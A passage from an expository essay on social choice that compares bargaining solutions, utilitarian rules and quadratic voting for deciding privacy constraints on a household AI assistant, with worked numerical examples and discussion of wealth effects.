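The choice between the two scale-invariant rules depends on whether one accepts the independence condition. If a law forbids any strictness above 0.5, the Nash solution stays at 0.4, which is still allowed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from one half to one third, because it gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could get, and the law lowers that maximum from 3 to 1.5 for each of the 40.

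Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash later had misgivings about independence. He also reports Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 objection that removing options can favour one party and should then change the agreement. The law in the example favours one party, since it removes only options that the 40 prefer to the agreement. Thomson calls the axiom "contraction independence" to avoid assuming that the removed options were irrelevant.

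The Nash solution can also make someone worse off when options are added. In an example in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), both parties first get 0.7. Adding options without removing any changes the Nash payoffs to 0.8 and 0.65. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity condition, which says that new options must not hurt one party if they leave the other's best possible result unchanged. The egalitarian solution meets a stronger condition, under which new options never hurt anyone.

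According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), the Nash solution tends to respond more strongly than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when one player has a bargaining advantage. It also cites some experimental evidence, from Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Preferences about dividing a payoff between two people may not carry over to a rule for a hundred people, where the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores how many are on each side.

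### Example B and vote-trading

In Example B, all four bargaining solutions adopt the recordings constraint and reject the purchases constraint, so that everyone gets 3 out of a possible 4. The disagreement point is again 0 for everyone, and partial constraints and gambles are allowed. The four rules reach this result in different ways:

- Egalitarian: each person gains 3, and no other agreement gives everyone an equal gain of more than 3.
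- Kalai–Smorodinsky: the most anyone could get is 4, so each person gets three quarters of it.
- Utilitarian: the total is 60 × 3 + 40 × 3 = 300, compared with 240 for neither constraint, 160 for both and 100 for purchases alone.
- Nash: weakening the recordings constraint slightly would cost each of the 40 three times as much as it gained each of the 60, which is too much for the larger number of gainers to outweigh. Adding a little of the purchases constraint would cost each of the 60 three times as much as it gained each of the 40.

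The rules agree partly because of the numbers used. If we multiply the 40's utilities by ten, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay the same. The utilitarian solution now adopts both constraints, because purchases are worth 400 in total to the 40 and 180 to the 60. The egalitarian solution lowers the strictness of the recordings constraint to about 0.13. Only the scale-invariant rules, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, reach the compromise from just the fact that each group cares three times as much about one question as about the other.

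This information still has to be collected. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that people can manipulate the utilitarian sum by multiplying their declared numbers. Multiplying has no effect under the Nash solution, but lying about how much one question matters relative to another does. If the 60 claimed to lose 2 from each constraint, when the true figures are 1 and 3, the Nash solution would set the strictness of the recordings constraint at 0.8. Each of the 60 would really get 3.2 and each of the 40 would get 2.4.

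The compromise in Example B is an exchange, much like Bill and Jack's, in which each group gives way on the question it cares about less. Buchanan and Tullock studied such trades among voters in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). If Example B required 70 votes to settle either question in either direction, the 60 would need votes from the 40, and the exchange could take place.

Vote-trading can harm people outside the trade. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a hundred farmers who vote on repairs to local roads and pay for them through taxes, although each road serves only a few farmers. A bare majority trade votes to get their own roads repaired, and the other farmers help pay for roads they never use.

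The same thing can happen with AI constraints. Suppose the users fall into three equal groups of parents, tenants and shop owners. Each parent gains 3 from the recordings constraint and loses 1 from the purchases constraint. Each tenant loses 1 from the recordings constraint and gains 3 from the purchases constraint. Each shop owner loses 4 from either. If the users vote on each constraint separately, both fail by two groups to one. If the parents and tenants trade votes, both pass. Each parent and each tenant then gains 2 overall, while each shop owner loses 8, which is more than a parent and a tenant gain combined. The trade would go ahead even if each shop owner lost 100, because the parents and tenants need to consider only their own intensities.

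Nash excluded this case by assuming that neither bargainer can affect the other without consent. If the shop owners also had to agree, they would refuse unless someone compensated them. Unanimous bargaining therefore protects outsiders from such trades, but it lets one person block an agreement that everyone else badly needs.

### The objection to comparing people

Counting intensity in Example A requires comparing intensities between people, and the economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish such a comparison. In 1938 he retold a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin and was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he thought this was an ethical assumption that evidence could not prove. Arrow went further and held that such comparisons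 have no meaning.

Doubt about adding up different people's happiness goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who was also the most famous advocate of doing so. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with his remark that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

John Harsanyi gave two arguments in the 1950s for maximising the sum of utilities. In one, an impartial observer chooses between outcomes as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In Example A, the constraint gives her a 40 per cent chance of 3, an expected value of 1.2, and rejecting it gives her a 60 per cent chance of 1, an expected value of 0.6, so she chooses the constraint. In the other, Harsanyi assumed that the individuals and the group all choose consistently among gambles, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility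 must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Neither argument removes the need for comparisons between people. The observer has to know that being one of the 40 and winning is three times as good as being one of the 60 and winning. The weighted sum needs weights that the theorem does not supply. Harsanyi thought human beings are similar enough to make these comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. This seems reasonable for the fear of being overheard at home, but it is less reliable when the observer shares the background of only one side.

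Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that rough comparisons of welfare between people can be enough to judge whether total welfare rose or fell. His example was the burning of Rome while Nero played his fiddle. We can say that the Romans' total welfare fell without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with anyone's loss, because it fell under every plausible comparison. In general, we allow a range of scales for each person's welfare and accept a judgement only if it holds for all of them.

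Sen's method works for both examples. Suppose one unit for each of the 40 is worth *k* units for each of the 60. In Example A, the constraint increases the total if 120*k* is more than 60, so *k* must be above 0.5. In Example B, the recordings constraint also increases the total only if *k* is above 0.5. The purchases constraint should fail if 180 is more than 40*k*, so *k* must be below 4.5. Someone who is confident only that *k* is between 0.5 and 4.5 can still recommend the compromise in Example B. This range narrows as the intensities get closer. If each person in Example B cared only 1.1 times as much about one question as about the other, *k* would have to be between about 1.36 and 1.65, and a rough comparison would seldom be enough. The method is most useful when the difference in intensity is large, which is also when people are most likely to object to majority rule.

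Money offers another common scale. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for an outcome, and Nash considered bargainers who can pay each other. If each bargainer values every extra dollar equally, his solution maximises the total profit and divides it equally. If the 1 and the 3 in Example A are dollars, the group would adopt the full constraint, which is worth $120 in total. Each of the 40 would pay $1.80 and each of the 60 would receive $1.20, leaving everyone $1.20 better off than under disagreement. If the constraint were instead worth $30 to each of the 40, everyone would gain $12.

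With payments, the Nash solution does respond to differences in intensity between people, and the 60 are paid for giving way. But a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so two people willing to pay the same amount may not have equally intense preferences.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

Another reply to Robbins is to put everyone on the same scale instead of looking for the true one. Pivato defends relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's utility at 0 for the disagreement point and 1 for the best agreement available to them, then maximises the sum. Multiplying someone's original numbers has no effect, because the normalisation cancels it. Pivato acknowledges that the rule stipulates that moving from 0 to 1 is morally equivalent for everybody, so that move counts as much for a man who visits one house with an assistant each year as for a woman who lives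 with an assistant.

In Example A, this assumption removes the difference in intensity that made majority rule look unfair. Each of the 60 gets 1 − *s* and each of the 40 gets *s*, so the sum is 60 − 20*s* and the best strictness is 0. Relative utilitarianism gives the same result as majority rule here, as it does on any single yes-or-no question. In Example B, relative utilitarianism divides everyone's numbers by 4 and picks the compromise. So equal scales help a minority only when there are several questions, or several levels of strictness that people value differently.

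In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) argues for relative utilitarianism on the basis of consistency under risk. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people who want it. Under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, she should toss a coin. But if she evaluates a gamble by averaging the values of its outcomes, as von Neumann–Morgenstern theory requires, the coin toss cannot be better than both of its possible outcomes. Peitler therefore requires that allowing gambles never rules out an agreement that was best without them. He proves that only relative utilitarianism satisfies this condition together with efficiency, scale invariance and some other standard conditions.

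Supporters of the coin toss will say it is fair because it gives both parties an equal chance. Peitler replies that they may be thinking of its other advantages. A public toss can make losing easier to accept, it is an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a toss made in secret by an unbiased arbitrator. He also cites the American Arbitration Association's claim that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases.

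The reply is less convincing for a group that will live under one rule for years. Relative utilitarianism gives the 40 in Example A no protection. If *s* is the share of recordings that stay in the home, a strictness of 0.4 is an ordinary compromise and involves no gamble. Someone might value this compromise because everyone gets something, a reason the argument about secret coin tosses does not address.

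Pivato also gives an argument resembling Harsanyi's impartial observer argument. Suppose a society has to choose one bargaining rule for a long random series of future problems, and each person is equally likely to occupy any position in each one. Under certain assumptions about how the problems arise, everyone expects to do better under relative utilitarianism than under any other scale-invariant rule. But the 40 in Example B lose every vote, so they have little reason to believe they are equally likely to occupy any position.

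The choice of normalisation can also change a result. Suppose a member of the group gains 4 from the recordings constraint and doesn't care about purchases. Her best package is worth 4 more than her worst, the same as for everyone else in Example B, so a 0-to-1 scale gives her the same total weight. If we instead gave everyone the same standard deviation across the four packages, we would have to multiply her numbers by about 0.79, because her standard deviation is 2 and everyone else's is about 1.58. The 0-to-1 scale therefore favours people who care about only one thing, compared with equalising standard deviations. Some forms of quadratic voting normalise in another way, by giving each voter an equal budget of voice credits.

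Any scale that depends on the available options also depends on the agenda. Suppose Example B had a third constraint, worth 12 to each of the 40 and 0 to each of the 60. Relative utilitarianism adopts it, since nobody objects. But the best result for each of the 40 is now worth 16, so their 3 for the recordings constraint becomes 3/16 instead of 3/4. Their combined weight on the recordings constraint drops from 30 to 7.5, while the 60 still have 15, so it fails. The Nash solution drops it too. Whoever sets the agenda could use this against the 40 by including something the 40 badly want and would have got anyway.

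### How the disagreement point changes the result

In all these calculations, everyone got 0 if they failed to agree. The next table changes that assumption for Example A and shows the Nash solution in each case.

| If they fail to agree | Each of the 60 gets | Each of the 40 gets | Nash strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer withdraws the features and sells the recordings | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
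| The manufacturer keeps half the features | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The 40 can buy a rival device with a fifth of the protection they want | 0 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| No constraint applies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The full constraint applies | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A group gets more from an agreement when it would do better without one. In the last two rows, one side already has everything it wants under the default and will refuse any change, so every bargaining solution keeps the default. Since 2024, some researchers have proposed settling safety specifications by bargaining. Anyone who does so has to decide what applies if the parties don't agree, and that choice can matter more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

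Under a shared rule, people who have no good alternative get some of the benefit of other people's alternatives. If only 20 of the 40 could buy the rival device, the Nash strictness would be about 0.48, and the other 20 would get the same protection. This partly answers the worry about the tenant whose landlord installed the assistant, but only if the tenant and the homeowner want the same thing and bargain over the same rule.

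People can also try to make disagreement worse for the other side. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases where threats play a role. If the 40 could credibly threaten a lawsuit that would leave each of the 60 half a unit worse off and the 40 no worse off, the Nash strictness in the first row would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The increase would reflect the 40's power to do harm, not how much they care about their recordings.

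The most natural default for a group that already votes is a majority vote. In Example B, this would give each of the 60 their full 4, so they would have no reason to bargain. The three people in the earlier example, who each strongly wanted one constraint and mildly opposed the other two, would have a reason. Majority rule gives each of them 2, and all three would agree to adopt every constraint and get 3. Bargaining with a majority vote as the default can therefore help people who win on some questions and lose on others, but not a permanent minority that faces a united majority.

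## Quadratic voting from its precursors to the efficiency theorem

Bargaining requires people to agree, and asking them how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate. Quadratic voting is meant to avoid both problems. People buy influence, and the price is set so that their best choice is to buy in proportion to how much they care.

Quadratic voting comes from economists' work on public goods, such as street lighting, which everyone gets whether or not they help pay. In 1954 Paul Samuelson argued that people would never reveal what these goods are worth to them, because anyone could gain by misreporting it. According to Tideman and Plassmann's *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (2016), his argument persuaded many economists that looking for an efficient procedure was pointless. Those who kept looking eventually found several, all based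 on the principle that people should pay the costs their choices impose on others.

### Charging people for changing the result

In 1961 William Vickrey described an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have had it. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves applied the same reasoning to collective decisions in the 1970s. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, each person states how much money their preferred option is worth to them, and the option with the larger total wins. A person pays only if their statement changes the result, and then pays the amount by which the other side would have won without them.

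Suppose one user values the recordings constraint at $3 and two others each value its defeat at $1. The constraint wins by $3 to $2. Without her report it would have lost by $2, so she pays $2. Claiming more than $3 would not change her payment, and claiming less than $2 would defeat a constraint that is worth $3 to her and that she could have had for $2. If the constraint were worth only $1.50 to her, claiming $3 would make her pay $2 for it. She does best by reporting her true value, whatever the others report.

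The rule gives the efficient result in Example A if the 1 and the 3 are dollars. The constraint wins by $120 to $60, and nobody pays, because no single person changes the result. But suppose two of the 60 agree to claim $1,000 each. Rejection then wins by $2,058 to $120. If either had stayed at home, rejection would still have won by $1,058 to $120, so neither pays. Lalley and Weyl write in *Quadratic Voting* (2015) that any two people who collude, or one person who manages to vote as two, can typically get whatever they want for free.

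The payments are another difficulty. The organisers cannot simply share them out among the voters, who would then have a reason to change their statements so that others paid more. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in a shorter paper also called *Quadratic Voting*, add that the amounts can be large and unpredictable, which makes the scheme hard to run without real money.

### From public goods to votes

In *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, Groves and Ledyard (1977) considered how much of each public good a government should provide. Consumers send the government messages about what they want, and the messages determine both the amounts and everyone's taxes. Groves and Ledyard found tax rules under which nobody gains by hiding what a public good is worth to them, provided that each person treats the others' messages as fixed. The resulting equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other allocation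 would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, Ledyard and Groves (1980) set out to prove that such equilibria exist, since otherwise the result would be empty.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) credits Groves and Ledyard's 1977 paper with the first use of a quadratic price for collective decisions. Their scheme applied to quantities that a government can adjust, such as the amount of street lighting, not to yes-or-no votes. In the setting they assumed, many other prices work equally well, so the paper gave no special reason to choose a quadratic one. Groves and Ledyard did not think their scheme would be practical to use directly, although small experimental groups had quickly reached the best result with a simpler version. *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?*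 (1983) gives an example suggesting that a large population might be unable to do so.

In *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited*, which had circulated since 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1980) replaced money with "influence points". The government announces a provisional amount of each public good, and people spend their points to push the amounts up or down. One point moves an amount by 1 unit, four points by 2 and nine points by 3, so influence is the square root of the points spent. When the pushes in each direction cancel out, the provisional amounts become final.

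Hylland and Zeckhauser showed that requiring the same number of points for each unit of influence would fail, because most people would put all their points on the one good they cared about most, and nobody would learn how much they cared about the others. When influence is the square root of the points spent, people spread their points so that their influence on each good is proportional to how much they value a change in it. Hylland and Zeckhauser also proved that, apart from a change of scale, no other formula does this in their model.

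In one of their examples, three people have ideal amounts of two public goods of (1, 1), (1, 10) and (10, 1), and each wants the outcome as close as possible to their ideal. The average of their ideals is (4, 4), but the procedure settles at about (2.9, 2.9). With equal points, everyone has the same total influence on the outcome, however far it is from their ideal. Points therefore measure how much a person cares about one good relative to another, not whether one person cares more than another.

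The scheme could set the strictness of the recordings constraint but could not settle a yes-or-no vote. Hylland and Zeckhauser also admitted that economists did not understand well how such a procedure would reach its final amounts. Their own method of repeated adjustment, though, seemed to work in a fairly general class of cases.

Alessandra Casella's storable votes (2005) do apply to yes-or-no questions. People can save a vote from one question and cast it on another. In Example B, everyone would have two votes. A voter who thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on either question puts both on the one she cares about more, so the recordings constraint passes by 80 to 0 and the purchases constraint fails by 120 to 0. This is the same compromise that the bargaining solutions selected. But suppose defeating the recordings constraint were worth 2.9 to each of the 60, just below the 3 that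 defeating the purchases constraint is worth to them. They would still put both votes on purchases, and the recordings constraint would still pass by 80 to 0, although the 60 would now lose a total of 174 and the 40 would gain only 120. A second vote on a question uses up one vote, just as the first does, so people cast the same ballots whether they care slightly more or much more about one question than the other.

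In February 2012 the economist Glen Weyl circulated the paper "Quadratic Vote Buying", in which he proposed quadratic voting for choices between two options and conjectured that it would be efficient in large groups. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently proposed a similar rule, but its organisers would have to know how widely people's valuations vary to set the price.

### Why the price is the square

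Let *u* be the amount of money that winning is worth to a voter, and suppose she thinks each vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by *p*. If she buys *v* votes, her expected benefit is *puv* and her cost is *v*². Each additional vote adds *pu* to the benefit, while its cost rises as she buys more, at a rate of 2*v*. She stops when the two are equal:

*pu* = 2*v*, so *v* = *pu*/2.

If *p* is the same for everyone, each person's votes are the same multiple of their own *u*, so the side with more votes has the larger total value.

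In Example A, suppose that *v* votes cost *v*² cents and that each vote seems to add two percentage points to the chance of winning. Each of the 60 expects a benefit of 2 cents per vote and buys one vote, where the marginal cost, 2*v*, is also 2 cents. Each of the 40 expects a benefit of 6 cents per vote and buys three votes for 9 cents. The constraint passes by 120 votes to 60.

With a constant price there is no such stopping point. If every vote costs 4 cents, the 60 buy none, because a vote is worth only 2 cents to each of them. Each of the 40 expects a profit of 2 cents on every vote and buys as many as she can afford.

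With a cubic price, the cost of additional votes rises too fast. Buying *v* votes costs *v*³, so the marginal cost is 3*v*² and people buy votes in proportion to the square root of *u*. Someone who cares three times as much buys only 1.73 times as many votes. Example A still gives the right result, by 69 to 60. But if winning were worth 2 to each of the 40, the constraint would lose by 57 to 60, even though winning would be worth 80 in total to its supporters and 60 to its opponents.

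In Lalley and Weyl's general formula, if *v* votes cost *v* to the power *x*, with *x* above 1, each person's votes are proportional to *u* to the power 1/(*x* − 1). The next table applies this to Example A, with votes scaled so that each of the 60 buys one vote.

| Cost of *v* votes | Votes for each of the 40 | Total for the 40, against 60 | How many times as much each of the 40 must care to win |
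|---|---|---|---|
| *v*^1.5 | 9 | 360 | more than 1.22 |
| *v*² | 3 | 120 | more than 1.5 |
| *v*³ | 1.73 | 69 | more than 2.25 |
| *v*⁵ | 1.32 | 53 | more than 5.06 |
| One vote each | 1 | 40 | cannot win |

Only the quadratic price sets the correct threshold, the ratio of 60 to 40. With a lower exponent, the 40 can win even when they have less to lose in total than the 60. As the exponent approaches 1, the side with the single most intense voter wins, however many people oppose her. As the exponent rises without limit, everyone buys the same number of votes, and the outcome is the same as under majority rule. Lalley and Weyl describe quadratic voting as the best intermediate point between this dictatorship and majority rule.

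Their uniqueness theorem covers every smooth cost function under which votes become steadily more expensive and a vote against costs the same as a vote in favour. If all voters have the same *p*, the side with the larger total value wins in every group if and only if the cost is a constant times *v*². Under any other cost function, voters do not buy votes in proportion to how much they care, so we can always construct a group in which the side with the smaller total value wins, as with the cubic price above.

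The square can also be derived in a way that connects it to Vickrey's principle. Suppose a voter adds a claim worth *X* dollars to her side, and the other side's lead without her is equally likely to be any amount near zero. She changes the result only if that lead is smaller than *X*, so doubling *X* doubles her chance of changing it. When she does, the others lose the amount of the lead, which averages *X*/2, so doubling *X* also doubles the average harm. The expected harm to others therefore quadruples. Tideman and Plassmann present the quadratic price as a charge for this expected harm. Lalley and Weyl caution that the reasoning fits only a population whose values are balanced on average, since otherwise the expected harm is far from quadratic in *X*.

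### The Lalley–Weyl theorem

The simple derivation assumes that everyone has the same chance of changing the result. Lalley and Weyl dropped this assumption and asked what voters would do if each worked out her own chance from what she expected the others to do. Their model has the following assumptions:

- The group chooses between two options.
- Each person's value is an independent draw from the same distribution. Everyone knows the distribution but sees only her own value. Values have an upper and a lower limit, and values near both limits are possible.
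- People pay for votes with money, and each person maximises her expected gain minus what she pays. A dollar counts the same for everyone.
- The result changes gradually, rather than all at once, when the vote is very close. A recount in a near-tie might have this effect.
- People with the same value buy the same number of votes, and nobody could do better by changing her own number while the others keep to theirs.

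They measured inefficiency on a scale from 0, where the side with the larger total value always wins, to 1, where it always loses. Tossing a coin scores one half. They proved that inefficiency approaches zero as the number of voters, *N*, grows. When the average value is not exactly zero, inefficiency falls in proportion to 1/*N*, so a group ten times as large has about a tenth of the inefficiency. When the average is exactly zero, they proved that inefficiency still approaches zero but only conjectured the rate.

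Weyl roughly estimated the inefficiency of quadratic voting using California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, adjusted so that the two sides' values balanced. The inefficiency was about 4.5 per cent for a group of 101 people and 0.0045 per cent for 100,001. More precise simulations suggested that his formula overstates the inefficiency by a factor of two or three in groups of moderate size.

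### Rare extreme voters

When the average value is not zero, the equilibrium is stranger than the simple derivation suggests. Suppose the supporters of a constraint have the larger total value, *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, and no opponent would gain more than $100 from winning. If the supporters led by 5 votes, one opponent could overturn the lead for a little over $25, and many would find that worthwhile. If they led by 20 votes, overturning the lead would cost over $400, and nobody would try. But a supporter's vote would then almost never matter, so the supporters would buy fewer. The lead therefore settles at around 10 votes, where overturning it is worthwhile only for an opponent who would gain close to the $100 maximum.

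The lead stays at around 10 votes even with a million voters, because each buys a tiny fraction of a vote. Lalley and Weyl call the rare person who buys enough votes to win alone an extremist. The chance that any given voter is an extremist is of the order of 1/*N*², so the chance that a group of *N* people contains one is of the order of 1/*N*. When there is an extremist, the side with the smaller total value usually wins, which accounts for the 1/*N* in the theorem. The possibility of an extremist also gives everyone else a reason to keep buying votes.

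Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that the assumption of an equal *p* is therefore false. An extremist has a much better chance of changing the result than other voters do. For almost everyone else, the chances become nearly equal as the group grows, so their votes are still close to proportional to their values.

### What the theorem does not cover

Weyl estimated how inefficient quadratic voting would be without the limits on how much anyone can care, if a few people had enormous values and the rest of the distribution resembled US incomes. Inefficiency would then fall only as 1/√*N* and could still be several per cent with many thousands of voters, though it would be negligible with millions.

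The theorem also assumes that people know the distribution of values. This might not hold if, for example, a news story about leaked recordings made everyone care more by an unknown amount. In Weyl's examples of this kind, quadratic voting was often somewhat inefficient however large the group, but never by more than 10 per cent. Majority rule did better only in a few cases where the two sides' values were known to be symmetrical. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for small groups, but computer calculations found losses of only a few per cent. These results are encouraging, but they come from selected examples and approximations by the method's inventor, who had also co-founded a company to commercialise it.

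The theorem assumes that voters act independently, so it does not cover collusion. It also measures value by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as intensity of preference.

Finally, efficiency concerns only the group's total benefit, so the losers may get almost nothing in return. Lalley and Weyl suggest returning the money by giving each person an equal share of what the others paid. In Example A, the 100 voters pay a total of $4.20. After the refund, each of the 60 losers is about 3 cents better off and each of the 40 winners about 5 cents worse off, not counting the effect of the constraint itself. When the same group bargained with payments, each of the 60 received $1.20 for giving way.

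### Equal voice credits

Organisers can avoid charging money by giving every voter the same budget of voice credits, which she can spend on votes but cannot sell or give away. One vote on a question takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9.

If the recordings constraint is the only question, voice credits produce the same outcome as majority rule. The credits have no other use, so everyone spends all of them. With 10 credits each, everyone casts √10, or about 3.16, votes, and the constraint fails by 190 to 126. The result would be the same if the 40 cared a hundred times as much.

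In Example B, each voter divides 10 credits between two questions. A voter who thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on either question will divide her votes in proportion to her intensities. Each of the 60 spends 1 credit on one vote against the recordings constraint and 9 credits on three votes against the purchases constraint. Each of the 40 casts three votes for the recordings constraint and one for the purchases constraint. The recordings constraint passes by 120 to 60, and the purchases constraint fails by 180 to 40. Everyone gets 3, as under the bargaining solutions.

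Equal budgets put everyone on a common scale. The voter in the previous section who gains 4 from the recordings constraint and doesn't care about purchases would spend all 10 credits on recordings and cast 3.16 votes. That is 0.79 times her intensity, the same factor as when we gave everyone the same standard deviation. Equal budgets and equal standard deviations always agree for separate yes-or-no questions whose values add, if voters divide their votes in proportion to their intensities.

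The compromise in Example B depends on that assumption. The vote on purchases is lopsided, so any of the 60 who foresees this has a reason to move credits to recordings, where the vote is closer. If all of the 60 divide their credits evenly, each casts 2.24 votes per question, for a total of 134 on each. Even if the 40 spend everything on recordings, they cast only 126 votes there. The 60 then win both questions, as they do under majority rule, without needing a secret agreement. If the groups were 58 and 42, dividing the credits evenly would no longer guarantee that the larger group wins both. The protection that voice credits give a permanent minority therefore depends on its size and on how well the majority can predict the votes.

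Foresight can also help the minority. The previous section added a third constraint, worth 12 to each of the 40 and nothing to the 60, which made the recordings constraint fail under relative utilitarianism. The recordings constraint also fails under quadratic voting if the 40 spend in proportion to their intensities, because they then cast only 31 votes for it against 60. But if they foresee that nobody will oppose the third constraint, they can spend almost nothing on it and save their credits for recordings.

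Lalley and Weyl (2018) describe a version of quadratic voting in which people can save credits for later decisions. They assume so many later decisions that each saved credit has a constant value to its owner. A single vote can then reflect intensity again. If the 1 and the 3 in Example A are amounts of saved credits, the constraint passes by 120 to 60. But the theorem about large groups applies to votes bought with money, and the uniqueness result for voice credits still assumes that everyone has the same *p*.

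They also define the best result as the one with the highest total value in credits, because they assume the society has already distributed the credits in a way it considers fair. This is a moral stipulation, like Pivato's decision to count everyone's move from 0 to 1 equally. Similarly, Tideman and Plassmann point out that Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme maximises value in points, which would generally be the same as maximising value in dollars only if a point were worth the same number of dollars to everyone.

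### Between majority rule and bargaining

The following table compares quadratic voting with the earlier rules. It assumes that votes are proportional to intensities, except in the single vote with equal credits, where everyone spends the whole budget.

| Rule | Example A | Example B | Example B if the 40 care ten times as much about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | No constraint | Neither | Neither |
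| Quadratic voting with money | Full constraint | Recordings only | Both |
| Utilitarian | Full constraint | Recordings only | Both |
| Quadratic voting with equal credits | No constraint | Recordings only | Recordings only |
| Relative utilitarian | No constraint | Recordings only | Recordings only |
| Nash | Strictness of 0.4 | Recordings only | Recordings only |

When people buy votes with money, quadratic voting gives the same results as adding up everyone's utility, and it requires the same comparison between people. When they vote with equal credits, it uses only the relative intensities of each person's own preferences, as the Nash solution does. Neither version reproduces the Nash compromise in Example A, because the vote must select one of the two options.

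Quadratic voting, like bargaining, uses information about preference intensity, but it is run as an election. A hundred strangers can vote separately without meeting, making offers or learning what the others want. They also have no disagreement point to argue about, because a vote produces a result whether or not anyone agrees to it.

For the same reason, nobody has a veto. One person who badly wants to keep the status quo can raise the number of votes needed to change it but cannot block the change until everyone else satisfies her. This removes the main danger of unanimous bargaining, but also some of its protection. In the previous section's example, each parent gains 3 from the recordings constraint, each tenant loses 1 and each shop owner loses 4. If they buy votes with money, the constraint fails by 5 votes to 3 for every group of one parent, one tenant and one shop owner. With 10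 credits each, a shop owner divides hers equally between the two constraints she opposes and casts 2.24 votes on each, so the recordings constraint fails by 3.24 to 3. By symmetry, so does the purchases constraint. The shop owners are safe without a veto, but with equal credits the margin is so small that parents and tenants could reverse both results by agreeing not to oppose each other's constraint.

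The lack of a veto also helps the 40 in Example B, who can win the recordings constraint under quadratic voting without the 60's consent. They could not get that consent by bargaining when a majority vote was the default. But somebody still has to adopt quadratic voting, and if the 60 know that these are the two questions, they would do better to keep majority rule. They have more reason to accept the change before the questions are known, when any of them might turn out to be in an intense minority.

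## Wealth, equal credits and the trials of quadratic voting

When votes cost money, people buy them in proportion to their willingness to pay, which depends on how much they would miss the money as well as on how much they care. Let *u* now be the utility a voter gets from winning, and let *b* be her marginal utility of money, which is the utility she gets from one more dollar. Winning is worth *u*/*b* dollars to her, so the formula from the previous section becomes

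*v* = *pu*/(2*b*).

Suppose money matters four times as much to each of the 40 in Example A as to each of the 60. Winning is still worth 3 to each of the 40 and 1 to each of the 60, but each of the 40 buys only 0.75 votes for every vote that a member of the majority buys. The recordings constraint fails by 30 votes to 60, even though its supporters would gain 120 units of utility and its opponents would lose only 60. The 40 lose whenever money matters more than twice as much to them as to the 60. If a dollar matters in inverse proportion to a person's wealth, as economists often assume, the 40 lose when each of them has less than half as much wealth as each of the 60. They would win if they became wealthy enough, even if everyone's preferences about recordings stayed the same.

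Paid votes still give the right result if rich and poor people want the same things equally strongly. Suppose half of each group in Example A is rich and half is poor, and money matters four times as much to the poor half. The 60 then buy 37.5 votes in total and the 40 buy 75. The constraint passes by two to one, the same ratio as the utilities.

The problem arises when rich and poor are on opposite sides. The next table reverses the groups, so that 60 poorer people support a constraint and 40 richer people oppose it. Defeating the constraint is worth 1 to each opponent. Money matters four times as much to each supporter as to each opponent.

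| Gain to each of the 60 if the constraint passes | Total utility at stake, for and against | Majority rule | Paid quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 to 40 | Passes | Fails, 7.5 votes to 40 |
| 2 | 120 to 40 | Passes | Fails, 30 votes to 40 |
| 3 | 180 to 40 | Passes | Passes, 45 votes to 40 |

Quadratic voting does better in the top row, where a lukewarm majority would otherwise overrule a minority with more to lose. Majority rule does better in the middle row and, in this example, whenever each supporter gains between 0.67 and 2.67. A constraint that stopped employers from using AI to watch their staff might well divide people like this.

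If the poor are the minority, as in the first version of Example A, paid votes never do worse than majority rule. Majority rule defeats the 40 however strongly they feel. Paid votes let them win once winning is worth more than 6 to each of them. The threshold should be only 1.5, but the two methods give different results only above 6, where the 40 plainly deserve to win. So differences in wealth can make paid votes fail a poor minority, but they are a reason to return to majority rule only when the rich are outnumbered.

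### Replies to the wealth objection

Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, proposed quadratic voting as a way to choose laws and candidates. Eric Posner is a law professor, and Weyl is the economist who introduced the method. One of their replies is that the square makes it expensive for anyone to buy a lot of influence. Suppose 20 of 100 voters hold 80 per cent of the tokens that buy votes, and everyone spends everything. If there are 100 tokens, each of the 20 has 4 and each of the other 80 has a quarter of a token. When each vote costs one token, the 20 have 80 per cent of the votes. When *v* votes cost *v*² tokens, each of the 20 casts 2 votes and each of the 80 casts half a vote, so both groups cast 40 and the rich group's share falls to 50 per cent. (Some of the experiments on AI behaviour in a later section use the same unequal split.)

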